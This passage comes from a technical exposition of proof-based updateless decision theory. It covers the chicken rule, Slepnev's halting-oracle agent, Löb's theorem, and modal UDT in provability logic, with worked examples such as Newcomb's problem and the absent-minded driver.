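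Another difficulty arises even when the world contains only one agent. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that almost always takes a poor action and takes the best one only if cosmic rays disturb its hardware. If it takes the best action, it has almost certainly been damaged and should pay a good deal to have itself reset. The conditional payoff of an unusual action therefore includes the consequences of whatever caused the action, as well as those of the action itself.

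We can add such a cost to the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the agent has to pay 8 for repairs whenever it malfunctions. If it normally takes 5, it takes 10 only when it malfunctions, so taking 10 appears to be worth 10 − 8 = 2. If it normally takes 10, taking 5 appears to be worth 5 − 8 = −3. In both cases the habit makes the alternative look worse, so the agent keeps to it, even though no spurious proof is involved.

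## Acting against any proof about oneself

A small chance of random action keeps every action possible, but it also changes how valuable the actions appear. Nesov found that the chicken rule keeps them possible without this side effect. Under this rule, the agent immediately takes any action that the theory proves it will not take. This prevents proofs that the agent will not take an action, which spurious proofs about that action depend on.

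In a comment under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov dates the explicit rule to April 2011, when he phrased it as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Later that year Slepnev described a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov noticed that the rule gave a much neater result there than it had for ordinary programs. Slepnev then published the model they had developed together.

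### The oracle model

The agent has a finite list of actions and a provability oracle for a formal theory, which is PA here.

```
def A():
    for a in actions:                                   # step 1
        if PA proves "A()≠a": return a
    for a in actions:                                   # step 2
        find a number u such that PA proves "A()=a → U()=u"
        if there is none: stop with an error
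    return the action with the highest u                # step 3
```

Slepnev calls step 1 "playing chicken with the universe". Step 2 can try the possible values of u in any order, including the orders that made the agents of the previous section fail. Two lemmas establish that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, where 1 means taking only the big box and 2 means taking both.

**Lemma 1.** PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000.

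Both conditionals follow from the text of U(), and the only fact about A() that the proof uses is that both calls return the same value. Slepnev thought that to prove this, PA needs only the fact that the oracle gives identical answers to identical questions.

**Lemma 2.** If PA is sound, it proves no other payoff for either action.

Suppose PA also proved A() = 1 → U() = 42. Together with Lemma 1, this would give two different values of U() if A() = 1, so PA would prove A() ≠ 1. In step 1 the agent would find that proof and return 1. PA would then have proved a false statement, which a sound theory never does. The same argument works for action 2 and for any other conflicting payoff.

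Step 1 never returns anything, because it would do so only if PA had proved a falsehood. Step 2 finds 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for two, the only values it can find, so step 3 returns 1.

A reader asked why anyone needs A() when a program that always returns 1 also solves Newcomb's problem. Slepnev answered that the same A() works for many different worlds. For example, it also cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

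The rule also blocks the argument from Löb's theorem in the five-and-ten problem. The harmful sentence there was φ, "taking 5 yields 5, and taking 10 yields 0". PA proves from the code of U() that taking 10 yields 10, so if PA also proved φ, it would prove A() ≠ 10. Step 1 would then make the agent take 10 and receive 10, which would make φ false. So if PA is sound, it does not prove φ.

### What the agent achieves

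Slepnev claims the agent is optimal relative to its theory. Suppose that PA is sound and that for every action a there is some u for which PA proves A() = a → U() = u. Then there is exactly one such u for each action, and the agent takes an action with the highest u and receives that u as its payoff.

The argument for Lemma 2 shows that no action has two provable payoffs. Since there is also no action that PA proves the agent won't take, the agent reaches step 3 and returns an action with the highest u. Like Slepnev's length-limited agent, it receives that payoff because its action makes the antecedent of a true conditional true.

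The claim does not cover worlds in which some action has no provable payoff. It also does not describe what another program would have received in the agent's place. The agent takes the action that PA proves best *for this agent*. PA's conditionals about the actions the agent rejects still have false antecedents, but PA can no longer derive the conditionals from the falsity of those antecedents.

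### Why PA cannot prove what the agent does

We have just proved that A() = 1 in Newcomb's problem, but PA cannot prove it. If it did, it would also prove A() ≠ 2, and the agent would return 2. PA cannot prove Lemma 2 either, since the lemma implies that some sentences have no proof in PA, and proving that would prove PA's consistency within PA.

Step 1 responds only to proofs in PA, so a theorem of a stronger theory does not trigger it. Slepnev suggested ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, as a theory in which his argument should work. One reader mistakenly assumed that we reason in the same theory as the agent, and argued that any theory able to carry out the argument must be unsound, because it proves A() = 1, hence A() ≠ 2, and so makes A() return 2. An agent could use ZFC in place of PA, but then we would have to assume that ZFC is sound.

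The stronger theory can be much weaker than ZFC. Another reader worked out what follows if PA refutes the first action the agent checks, which we can take to be action 1. Each line is a theorem of PA.

1. □(A() ≠ 1) → A() = 1, from the code of A().
2. □□(A() ≠ 1) → □(A() = 1), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □(A() ≠ 1) → □□(A() ≠ 1), by D3.
4. □(A() ≠ 1) → □(A() = 1), from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(A() ≠ 1) → □⊥, from line 4, since PA would prove a sentence and its negation.

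So PA refutes the first action only if PA is inconsistent. The second action is slightly different, because step 1 reaches it only if PA has not refuted the first. Suppose PA proves A() ≠ 2. Then PA also proves that this proof exists, and by line 5 it proves that if PA is consistent, the agent does not return 1 in step 1. It therefore proves "if PA is consistent, then A() = 2". Combined with A() ≠ 2, this gives a proof in PA that PA is inconsistent, so PA+1 is inconsistent. PA+2 rules this out by its extra axiom, so it proves that neither refutation exists and that the agent takes one box. Each additional action requires one more step up the series.

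Consistency of the agent's theory is not enough. Suppose the agent uses PA with the false axiom □⊥ added, the first section's example of a consistent but unsound theory. According to this theory, every sentence has a proof, including A() ≠ 1. It therefore proves that the agent returns 1 in the first check, and so proves A() ≠ 2. Since the theory is consistent, it does not prove A() ≠ 1. The first check therefore fails, the second succeeds, and the agent returns 2 and receives 1,000. If it had checked action 2 first, it would have taken one box and received a million. The agent always takes the second action on its list, whatever the payoffs.

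### Is this self-sabotage?

Benson-Tilsen doubts that the chicken rule is a wholly satisfactory solution, because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule.

The agent does lose some self-knowledge, but the loss is narrow. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, points out that the rule only has to make sentences such as "I cooperate" unprovable. Conditionals such as "if I cooperate, so does the other player" can remain provable, and the agent uses these to choose. In the discussion, Nesov suggests that controlling an event may mean being unable to predict it outright but able to predict it on the assumption of each of one's own actions. This seems a good reply to the charge of sabotage, although it leaves open whether the agent would keep the rule.

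The rule is harder to apply to agents that use probabilities, because they cannot evaluate an action that has probability zero. The obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is to take any action immediately if its probability is zero. Benson-Tilsen notes that in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, developed by Paul Christiano and colleagues, this rule may give the action only an infinitesimal probability, smaller than every positive real number. Benson-Tilsen reads these difficulties as weak evidence that an agent that knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs must limit its self-knowledge somehow, and as a reason to study agents that do not know them all.

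### Doing without the oracle

No computer can run the oracle model. Soares and Fallenstein answer this objection to their own procedure by saying that a definition of the best choice has to come first, which is a reasonable but limited reply. However, the protection against spurious proofs does not depend on the oracle.

Nesov treats the chicken rule as a case of the diagonal argument that proves the halting problem unsolvable. Suppose a universal predictor could determine what any program will do. A program could run the predictor on itself, wait for the answer and do the opposite, so no such predictor exists. An agent can use the same trick against a predictor of limited power that it can simulate. In the chicken rule, the predictor is the agent's own theory.

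Without an oracle, the agent only needs to avoid predicting its action until it has acted. In Newcomb's problem the two conditionals of Lemma 1 have short proofs, each of length at most L. An agent that searches proofs in order of length finds both by length L, so it can apply the chicken rule to proofs up to some limit and then choose. If the limit is only L, PA may still prove a rival conditional, such as A() = 1 → U() = 0, in length L or less. But joining that proof to the correct one gives a refutation of A() = 1 that is only a few steps longer than 2L. An agent that extends the chicken rule to proofs of that length would find the refutation and return 1, which cannot happen if PA is sound. So for this agent no rival conditional has a proof of length L or less, and it takes one box.

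This approach requires the designer to know L. A commenter pointed out that the limit is part of the agent's code, so raising it might lengthen the proofs about the agent, which would require a higher limit, and so on. Nesov agreed that this could happen. It does not happen in Newcomb's problem, because the proofs there don't depend on the internals of A(). In other worlds, the designer would need a bound L that still holds after the limit is raised.

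A variant from 2023 needs no such number. The agent looks for a payoff and for a refutation at the same time, one action after another:

```
def A():
    for a in actions:
        for n in 1, 2, 3, ...:
            examine all PA proofs of length n
            if one proves "A()≠a": return a
            if one proves "A()=a → U()=u":
                store u for a, and go on to the next action
    return the action with the highest stored u
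```

This is an ordinary program, and it stops as long as PA proves some payoff for every action. Let n be the length of the shortest proof that gives a payoff for a. If PA is consistent, it has no refutation of A() = a of length n or less. If it had one, the agent would find it and return a. PA could verify this by checking the finite run, so it would prove both A() = a and A() ≠ a. (The oracle model needed soundness, not just consistency, because PA cannot check a run that consults an oracle.) A proof that first refutes A() = a and then infers a payoff is longer than the refutation it contains, so the payoff the agent stores cannot come from such a proof.

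The guarantee is weaker than Nesov's. The agent stores the first payoff it finds, so it can still accept a misleading conditional if the proof is shorter than the correct one and does not use a refutation. The counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture in the previous section had roughly this kind of conditional. Nesov's longer search excludes every rival within the limit, whatever its origin, but only for someone who already knows how long the correct proofs are.

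### Actions without a provable outcome

In step 2 the agent stops with an error if PA proves no payoff for some action. A reader proposed giving such actions a payoff of zero and continuing. Slepnev agreed that this would work as a program but was unwilling to call its choices optimal. Zero is also arbitrary. Subtracting two million from every payoff in a problem would change no preferences, but it would make any action without a proven payoff look better than all the others.

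Slepnev associated the difficulty with games between players that are not exact copies. Soares and Fallenstein add environments that involve chance, and settings where PA is too weak to prove the relevant statements. PA may well be too weak when other agents are looking for proofs about what this one will do.

A very small difference between two players is enough to prevent cooperation. Suppose A() and B() both run the oracle model in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before. In step 1, A() first checks for a refutation of defecting, while B() first checks for a refutation of cooperating. Each player cooperates with an exact copy of itself, but they fail to cooperate with each other, even though neither check ever succeeds if PA is sound.

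To see why, consider again PA with the false axiom □⊥. According to this theory, every sentence has a proof, so each player's first check succeeds. A() then defects and B() cooperates, so A() receives 3 and B() receives 0. The theory is consistent and includes all the theorems of PA. So if PA proves what A() receives if it defects, that payoff must be 3, and if PA proves what B() receives if it cooperates, that payoff must be 0.

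B() therefore does not cooperate, because cooperating gives it at most 0 and defecting always gives it more. Suppose A() reached step 3. It would have a value of 3 for defecting, the highest payoff in the game, so it would defect. Since PA is sound, it would receive 3, but that requires B() to cooperate, which B() does not do. So A() never reaches step 3. It stops with an error, although its opponent differs from it only in the order of two checks that always fail.

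Without the chicken rule, an agent can fail because of Löb's theorem even if it has a stronger oracle. Suppose the agent surveys all theorems of the form A() = a → U() ≥ u, returns the action with the highest u, and stops with an error if there is no highest u. Let E be the sentence "the agent stops with an error". If PA proves E, then it proves A() ≠ a for every action a, and so proves A() = a → U() ≥ u for every u. There is then no highest u, so the agent stops with an error. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □E → E and, by Löb's theorem, E.

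Another repair keeps the rule but has each agent go through all the theorems of PA in a single list and act on the first refutation it finds. Two agents with different lists have the same problem, unless PA can prove that their lists lead them to matching actions. Slepnev claimed only that the result carries over to players with identical code, and he said in the discussion that he had no good solution for other players. The argument above suggests that the code must be literally identical.

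### What the imagined alternatives are like

Since PA refutes no action, we can add A() = a to PA for any a without producing a contradiction. Nesov at first thought this solved a long-standing problem, because it gives a consistent theory of what follows from each action, including those the agent does not take. He soon found it less interesting. One could get something similar by replacing A() with an equivalent program that PA cannot analyze, although this requires first finding every copy of A() in the world, which was the original problem.

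These alternatives are also odd. A model of PA is a structure in which all of PA's axioms are true. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on form the standard model, but PA also has non-standard models, which contain "numbers" larger than all of these. By Gödel's completeness theorem, PA proves a sentence exactly when it is true in every model. The agent therefore accepts A() = a → U() = u if U() returns u in every model where A() returns a.

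In the standard model, A() returns 1 in Newcomb's problem. To evaluate taking both boxes, the agent relies on models in which A() returns 2. PA can show that the agent returns 1 if neither action has a refutation, so A() returns 2 only in models where step 1 makes it do so. These models contain a "proof" of A() ≠ 2. No actual proof of this exists, so the "proof" is a non-standard number that satisfies the formula Proof(p, x) without encoding a finite proof.

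So the agent asks what would happen if it took both boxes by considering worlds in which PA seems to prove that it will not, and in which it takes both boxes for that very reason. This does no harm in Newcomb's problem, because the contents of the boxes do not depend on what PA proves. But a world can be sensitive to the difference:

```
def U():
    if A() == 2:          return 5
    if PA proves "A()≠1": return 0
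    return 10
```

Intuitively, action 1 is better. If PA is sound, then whenever it proves that an agent does not take action 1, the agent does not take it. So an agent that takes action 1, such as a program that simply returns 1, always receives 10.

The oracle agent takes action 2. Let P be the sentence A() = 1 → U() = 0. PA can reason as follows.

1. Suppose P has a proof, A() returns 1, and A() ≠ 1 has no proof.
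2. Then step 1 did not choose the action. The agent found a payoff for each action in step 2: 0 for action 1, by P, and 5 for action 2, from the code of U(). It found no other payoffs, since a second payoff for action 1 would have given a refutation of A() = 1, and one for action 2 would have made the agent return 2.
3. The agent therefore returned 2, which contradicts line 1.
4. So if P has a proof and A() returns 1, then A() ≠ 1 has a proof, and U() returns 0.
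5. Line 4 amounts to □P → P, so PA proves P by Löb's theorem.

The agent compares 0 with 5 and takes 5. The modal version of the theory, which needs no separate chicken rule, makes the same choice.

One reply is that this world is contrived, since its reward depends on what PA proves about the agent, and someone can write a world to defeat any given agent. A stronger theory also helps here. An agent that reasons in PA+1 and checks action 1 first can prove that PA does not refute A() = 1, because such a refutation would make PA inconsistent. It therefore takes action 1 and receives 10. But we could rewrite U() to depend on proofs in PA+1, and the new agent would fail as the old one did.

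The example is troubling mainly because nothing in the agent's reasoning indicates a problem. When two slightly different players meet in the Prisoner's Dilemma, PA proves too little and the agent stops with an error. In this example, PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, the agent takes the provably best one, and Slepnev's optimality claim holds as stated. Anyone who thinks that action 1 would have yielded 10 has to reject a valid proof about what follows from taking it, while anyone who accepts the proof has to say that this agent could have taken action 1 only in a world where PA had proved that it wouldn't. The same disagreement is central to the Troll Bridge problem.

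## Modal updateless decision theory

So far, each claim about the oracle agent has needed its own argument, and several of these arguments use Löb's theorem in ways that are easy to get wrong. Modal UDT is a version of proof-based UDT that replaces these arguments with a short calculation. It describes the agent and the world as formulas of GL, the modal logic of provability, instead of as programs. Slepnev published the definition in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* under his forum name, cousin_it (2017).

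### An agent and a world as two sentences

Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, introduces the idea with an offer of chocolate. If the agent says "yes" it gets some chocolate, and if it says "no" it gets none. Let A be a sentence of arithmetic that is true if the agent says yes, and U a sentence that is true if it gets the chocolate. The agent says yes exactly when PA proves that saying yes leads to chocolate. This gives two equations:

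- U ↔ A
- A ↔ □(A → U)

The diagonal lemma guarantees that such sentences exist. Substituting the first equation into the second gives A ↔ □(A → A). PA proves A → A because it is a tautology, so A is true and the agent gets its chocolate.

Suppose the offer rewards "no" instead, so that U ↔ ¬A. The second equation becomes A ↔ □(A → ¬A), which simplifies to A ↔ □¬A. If A were true, PA would prove ¬A. It would also prove A, because the proof of ¬A that makes A true can be verified in PA. So as long as PA is consistent, A is false, and the agent again gets the chocolate.

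The post by cousin_it adds two cases in which the answer makes no difference. If U is true whatever the agent says, then A is true. If U is false whatever the agent says, we again get A ↔ □¬A, and A is false. Of the four cases, this last one is the only one in which the agent gets no chocolate, and neither answer would have got it any.

He calls the relation between A and U "logical causality", although one sentence of arithmetic does not cause another to be true in the ordinary sense. Abram Demski objected to the name in the comments, arguing that a theory of logical causality should also cover suppositions such as π = 3, which have nothing to do with anyone's choice. His objection seems right, because the method gives a meaning only to suppositions about what the agent does.

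### The logic GL

The formulas of GL contain propositional variables, the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), the usual connectives and □. Its axioms are all the tautologies of propositional logic, together with every formula of these two forms:

- □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ)
- □(□φ → φ) → □φ

It has two rules of inference. From φ and φ → ψ we may infer ψ, and if φ is a theorem then so is □φ. The first form is D2 and the second rule is D1, both familiar from the proof of Löb's theorem. The second form is Löb's theorem as PA itself proves it. D3 does not have to be an axiom, because it follows from the others.

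Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence that results from replacing its variables with arithmetical sentences and reading □ as provability in PA.

The most useful theorem about GL for this subject is the fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975. It says that if every occurrence of the variable p in a formula φ(p) lies inside some □, then there is a formula ψ without p such that GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ). Any two such formulas are provably equivalent, so the equation p ↔ φ(p) has essentially one solution. Because ψ does not contain p, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theorem as showing that self-reference is not really necessary.

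Gödel's sentence, for example, satisfies p ↔ ¬□p, whose solution is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. Henkin's sentence satisfies p ↔ □p, whose solution is ⊤. The agent that gets chocolate for saying no satisfies p ↔ □¬p, whose solution is □⊥.

The theorem fails without the condition about □. If p occurs outside □ on the right side, the equation may have no solution, as with p ↔ ¬p, or every sentence may be a solution, as with p ↔ p. The theorem also holds for several equations at once, which an agent with more than two actions requires.

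*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) derives a version of uniqueness for arithmetic. If PA proves that two sentences satisfy the same equation of this kind, it also proves that they are equivalent. This holds even when one sentence concerns the output of a complicated program and the other is a short formula such as □⊥.

### Evaluation by levels

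Such equations are easy to solve when no other variables are left. We work out the truth value of each formula at level 0, then at level 1, and so on. The ordinary connectives work as usual within a level, and □φ holds at a level if φ holds at every lower level. Level 0 has no levels below it, so every □ statement holds there, including □⊥.

Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* uses Gödel's sentence, p ↔ ¬□p, as its example. At level 0, □p holds, so p is false. At every higher level, □p fails because p is false at level 0, so p is true. The sentence ¬□⊥ is also false at level 0 and true at every higher level.

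If p occurs only inside □, its value at each level depends only on its values at lower levels, which we already know. The procedure can therefore always continue, and it produces the only possible sequence of values.

The sequence also settles eventually. Once a □ statement fails at one level, it fails at all higher levels, so each □ statement in the equation can change at most once. If none of them changes from one level to the next, every formula has the same value at both levels, and nothing changes afterwards. An equation with k different □ statements therefore settles by level k.

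The levels correspond to the theories PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on. The sentence □⊥ holds only at level 0, □□⊥ holds at levels 0 and 1, and ⊥ preceded by n boxes holds at the first n levels. The negation of this last sentence is the axiom that turns PA into PA+n, and it holds from level n upward. So PA+n proves a formula without variables exactly when it holds at level n and every higher level. At level n, PA+n is the first theory in the series that counts as inconsistent.

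If PA is sound, all of these theories are consistent, so no single level describes the actual numbers. A formula's truth value in the actual numbers is the value it keeps at all sufficiently high levels. If it holds from level n upward, it is a theorem of PA+n, which is also sound, so the formula is true. If it fails from level n upward, its negation is true by the same argument.

The method relies on Krister Segerberg's 1971 theorem that GL proves exactly those formulas that hold at every point of every finite tree, where □φ holds at a point if φ holds at all points further out along its branches. If a formula has no variables, its truth value at a point depends only on how far the tree extends beyond that point, so a single sequence of levels can replace all the trees. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a tutorial on using these trees for games, describes them as a way to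 keep track of levels of quotation: reality, a player's picture of the opponent, the opponent's picture of the player within that picture, and so on.

### From oracle programs to formulas

The chocolate equations came directly from a story. They can also come from the code of an agent with a provability oracle, as in this example:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1: return 10
    else:        return 5

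def A():
    if PA proves "A()=1 → U()=10": return 1
    return 2
```

Let a stand for A() = 1 and u for U() = 10. From the code of U(), PA proves u ↔ a. From the code of A(), it proves a ↔ □(a → u). These are the chocolate equations again, and their solution for a is ⊤. Since PA proves that the sentence A() = 1 satisfies the same equation as ⊤, uniqueness implies that PA proves A() = 1. (A() calls an oracle, so it is not an ordinary program, but "A() returns 1" is still a sentence of arithmetic, because arithmetic can express what the oracle's answers are.)

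The same steps work for larger programs. We read the equations off the code, with one variable for each action and one for each outcome, and solve them in GL, usually by levels. Because the solution is unique, it also holds for the program. Fallenstein had hoped for something like this in a comment under cousin_it's post, suggesting an "interpreter" that would take UDT as a program with an oracle and evaluate it through modal logic.

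The same comment defines a decision theory as a list of formulas, one for each action, in which every variable lies inside □. It defines a decision problem as a list of formulas, one for each outcome, which may mention the agent's action inside or outside □. Exactly one formula in each list must be true, since the agent takes one action and gets one outcome.

The agent and the world differ in this way because U() can call A() and use the answer, as in Newcomb's problem, but A() can't also call U(). If it did, each call would start another, and neither program would return. The agent can only reason about what U() does, which for a proof-based agent means asking what PA proves. If the agent's formula could mention the outcome outside □, it could be a ↔ ¬u. In a world with u ↔ a, this would give a ↔ ¬a, which has no solution.

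Because of the restriction, substituting the world's formulas into the agent's puts everything they contain, including the agent's action, inside □. The fixed-point theorem then applies, so every modal decision theory yields exactly one action in every modal decision problem.

The world's formulas may mention the action both inside and outside □. A plain a represents a predictor that runs the agent, while □a represents one that looks for a proof of the agent's action. These two predictors can lead to very different results.

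Some worlds can't be translated into modal formulas, because the formulas can express which action the agent takes and what PA proves about it, but not how its code is written. Barasz and colleagues prove a similar result for a Prisoner's Dilemma player that cooperates only with exact copies of its own source code. No modal formula describes this player, because it can treat two opponents differently even when PA proves that they always behave alike. This limit seems a fairly small loss for UDT, since few people would blame a decision theory for doing badly in a world that rewards agents for how their code is written.

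### The definition of modal UDT

Modal UDT expresses the earlier search in GL. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome u, it looks for the first action a on its list for which □(a → u) holds, and takes that action if it finds one. If it finds none for any outcome, it takes a default action, here the first on its list. The oracle model would have stopped with an error in this case.

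The formula for action a is true, and the agent takes a, if □(a → u) holds for some outcome u and no earlier question in this order has the answer "yes". The formula for the default action is also true if every answer is "no".

The definition by cousin_it describes the same choice differently. The agent first collects all provable conditionals from actions to outcomes, then takes the action that goes with the best outcome, using the order of the actions to settle ties. With two actions, a and ¬a, and two outcomes, of which the agent prefers o to ¬o, this becomes

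a ↔ □(a → o) ∨ (□(a → ¬o) ∧ ¬□(¬a → o)).

The agent takes a if a provably leads to the good outcome. It also takes a if a provably leads to the bad outcome, as long as ¬a does not provably lead to the good one. In this second case, the agent has found no proof that either action leads to the good outcome, and a comes before ¬a on its list.

### Newcomb's problem, level by level

Slepnev writes Newcomb's problem with four sentences. A is true if the agent takes one box, and P is true if the predictor expected this. B1 is true if the agent gets the 1,000 from the small box, and B2 if it gets the 1,000,000 from the big one. The world consists of three equations:

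- P ↔ A (the predictor runs the agent, so it is always right)
- B1 ↔ ¬A (the agent gets the small box if it takes both)
- B2 ↔ P (the big box is full if the predictor expected one-boxing)

The agent's list of outcomes begins with 1,001,000, the payoff for getting both prizes. No agent can reach this outcome here, but the list is drawn from the description of the boxes, and the agent can find out which outcomes its actions lead to only by searching for proofs. The next outcomes are 1,000,000 and 1,000. For each outcome, the agent checks one-boxing before two-boxing.

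The first three questions are enough to determine what it does. In the table, "one" and "two" stand for taking one box and taking both.

| Level | □(one → 1,001,000) | □(two → 1,001,000) | □(one → 1,000,000) | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | yes | one box | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | no | yes | yes | two boxes | 1,000 |
| 2 | no | no | yes | one box | 1,000,000 |
| 3 and above | no | no | yes | one box | 1,000,000 |

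At level 0 every □ statement holds, so the answer to the first question is "yes" and the agent takes one box. The world's equations contain no □, so they hold at level 0 as at every other level, and the payoff is 1,000,000.

At level 1 the agent evaluates its questions at level 0. It took one box there and did not get 1,001,000, so the answer to the first question is now "no". Because it did not take two boxes at level 0, the conditional "two → 1,001,000" is vacuously true there, and the answer to the second question is "yes". The agent therefore takes both boxes and gets 1,000.

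At level 2, this conditional also has a counterexample, at level 1, so the answer to the second question is "no". The third question is about one-boxing and 1,000,000. Its conditional follows from the world's equations, so it holds at every level, and the agent takes one box. The first two answers can never return to "yes" and the third never becomes "no", so the agent takes one box at all higher levels. In the actual numbers, then, modal UDT takes one box and gets a million.

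We can also find the answer by algebra. Since nobody can get both prizes, "one → 1,001,000" amounts to ¬A, and "two → 1,001,000" amounts to A. The third conditional is provable. The agent's whole formula therefore shrinks to

A ↔ □¬A ∨ ¬□A,

and its solution is A ↔ □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥. In words, the agent takes one box if PA is inconsistent or PA+1 is consistent. The first half gives the "one box" at level 0 and the second half gives it from level 2 upward.

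Neither PA nor PA+1 proves that the agent takes one box, because the agent takes two boxes at level 1. PA+2 does prove it. This agrees with what a reader of the halting-oracle post had found for the oracle agent by a much longer argument.

The details of the list affect the agent's choice at low levels but not its final choice. If the agent checks two-boxing first, it takes two boxes at level 0 and one box from level 1 upward, so PA+1 already proves that it takes one box. If we remove 1,001,000 from the list, the agent first checks whether one-boxing leads to 1,000,000. This check succeeds at every level, so the agent takes one box at every level and PA proves that it does.

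### Why it needs no chicken rule

The definition omits the chicken rule, which tells an agent to take any action that PA proves it won't take. In a comment under his own post, cousin_it noted the omission and said he could not remember why the earlier versions had needed the rule. Fallenstein pointed to the halting-oracle model, in which the agent looks for only one payoff for each action and so needs protection against a spurious low one.

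Searching from the best outcome down provides this protection by itself, because a proof of ¬a would also give a proof that a leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take a, unless an earlier action on its list also provably leads there. Demski said in the same discussion that the procedure implicitly contains a sort of chicken rule. Fallenstein had learned of the idea from Will Sawin, who apparently credited it to Slepnev.

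In Newcomb's problem, the hidden chicken rule appears in the formula A ↔ □¬A ∨ ¬□A, where A means that the agent takes one box. The agent takes one box if PA proves that it won't. Otherwise, it takes two boxes if PA proves that it takes one. If PA proves neither, it takes one box. The oracle model follows exactly these instructions in Newcomb's problem, including both checks of its explicit chicken rule. Checking for the outcome of 1,001,000 replaces that explicit rule, because no action can produce this outcome, so an action provably leads to it exactly when PA refutes the action.

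An earlier version of the post omitted the exception about earlier actions and said that the agent never finds a spurious proof. Fallenstein showed that this was false, using an agent that can take 10 or 5, checks 10 first and has only these two payoffs on its list. PA proves that this agent takes 10, so it also proves that the agent does not take 5, and therefore that if the agent takes 5, it gets 10. This last proof is spurious but harmless, because the agent already gets the best payoff on the list.

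Fallenstein's corrected claim is that either the agent gets the best outcome on its list or no spurious proof of this kind exists. This matches what we found for the program version of this search. Cousin_it accepted the correction. The claim concerns proofs that start by refuting an action, and it does not protect the agent in a world whose payoffs depend on what PA proves.

The world at the end of the discussion of the chicken rule is of this sort. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it pays 0. With the payoffs 10, 5 and 0 on the list and action 1 first, the levels are as follows:

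- At level 0 the agent takes action 1. Every □ statement holds at this level, including "PA proves that the agent does not take action 1", so the payoff is 0.
- At level 1 it takes action 2, because it has not yet tried action 2 and the conditional "action 2 → 10" is vacuously true at level 0. The payoff is 5.
- From level 2 upward neither action provably leads to 10, and action 1 does not provably lead to 5. Action 2 does, so the agent takes it.

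PA therefore proves that action 1 leads to a payoff of 0, and this conditional is non-vacuously true only at level 0. Checking action 2 first makes no important difference, since the agent then takes action 1 at level 1, where the payoff is also 0.

Low levels play the role here that non-standard models played for the oracle agent. An agent takes other actions at every level below the lowest one at which it takes an action a, so the sentence "PA proves that the agent does not take a" holds at that lowest level. If the agent ultimately prefers another action, it may never take a at any higher level, and its evaluation of a then depends entirely on that one level.

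### Strategies and expected payoffs

An "action" in these formulas can also be a complete strategy, and an "outcome" can be a probability or an average. Slepnev shows this with a version of the absent-minded driver problem, which Piccione and Rubinstein published in 1997. To get home, a driver has to continue at the first of two identical intersections and exit at the second, but can't remember which one they are at. The driver sees a fair coin toss at each intersection and can act differently on heads and on tails.

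The driver has four strategies: always continue, continue only on heads, continue only on tails, and always exit. The two tosses have four equally likely outcomes. Continuing only on heads gets the driver home when the tosses are heads and then tails, which is one case in four. Continuing only on tails also works in one case, and the other two strategies never work.

The agent's list of outcomes runs from "home in all four cases" down to "home in none". If it checks the strategies in the order above, it follows each of them once, at levels 0 to 3, because an untried strategy vacuously leads to the best outcome. By level 4, each false claim about a strategy has a counterexample. The agent then chooses to continue on heads only, and does so at all higher levels. It gets home with probability 1/4, the best possible result even for a driver who can continue with any probability p, since p(1 −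 p) is never more than 1/4.

The same pattern holds in every world whose formulas contain the action only outside □, provided that the best outcome on the list is unattainable. An agent with m actions takes each of them once at levels 0 to m − 1, then takes the best one from level m onward. PA+m therefore proves which action the agent takes. With two actions, this is the sequence we found in Newcomb's problem.

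Counterfactual mugging has the same form. The agent chooses between the strategies "pay on tails", with an average payoff of 4,950, and "refuse on tails", with an average payoff of 0, and it pays. Demski noted in a comment on cousin_it's post that outcomes can stand for expected values in this way if the agent knows the exact probabilities. He thought this approach was unrealistic for complicated situations, where nobody can calculate the expected values exactly, and suggested that the agent could look for provable lower bounds instead.

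### Calculating the answer

The levels give a mechanical way to compute what modal UDT does. If there are m actions and n outcomes, and the world's formulas contain no □, the agent has mn questions, each answer can change only once, and the calculation ends by level mn. If the world's formulas do contain □, there are a few more statements to track. An ordinary computer can do this calculation quickly, even though it could not run the agent's own search, which relies on an oracle. The general problem of deciding whether a formula with variables is a theorem of GL is harder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is also decidable, using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula.

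Slepnev writes that sentences of PA, formulas of GL and programs with a provability oracle give equivalent agents, and that programs that search for proofs up to a fixed length are "almost" equivalent. The modal version has a practical advantage because questions about its agents are decidable, while the behavior of arbitrary programs is not.

Barasz and colleagues checked their results with a program, written by two of them, that uses this kind of evaluation to determine how modal agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Fallenstein and Soares later added modal UDT to it. On a variant of Newcomb's problem, the program's output contradicted a result they thought they had proved on a whiteboard, and when they rechecked the proof they found a mistake.

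## When modal UDT is optimal, and problems built to defeat a given theory

Modal UDT gets the best available payoff in Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and the absent-minded driver problem. No decision theory can do this in every problem, because a problem can be built to penalize a particular theory. For example, Omega could fill the big box for everyone except agents whose code implements UDT, and few people would count UDT's poor result there as a mistake. A useful claim about optimality therefore needs a definition of a fair problem. Fallenstein gave one in the language of GL and used it to prove two theorems, one of which is discouraging for UDT and the other encouraging.

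### Problems in which only the action matters

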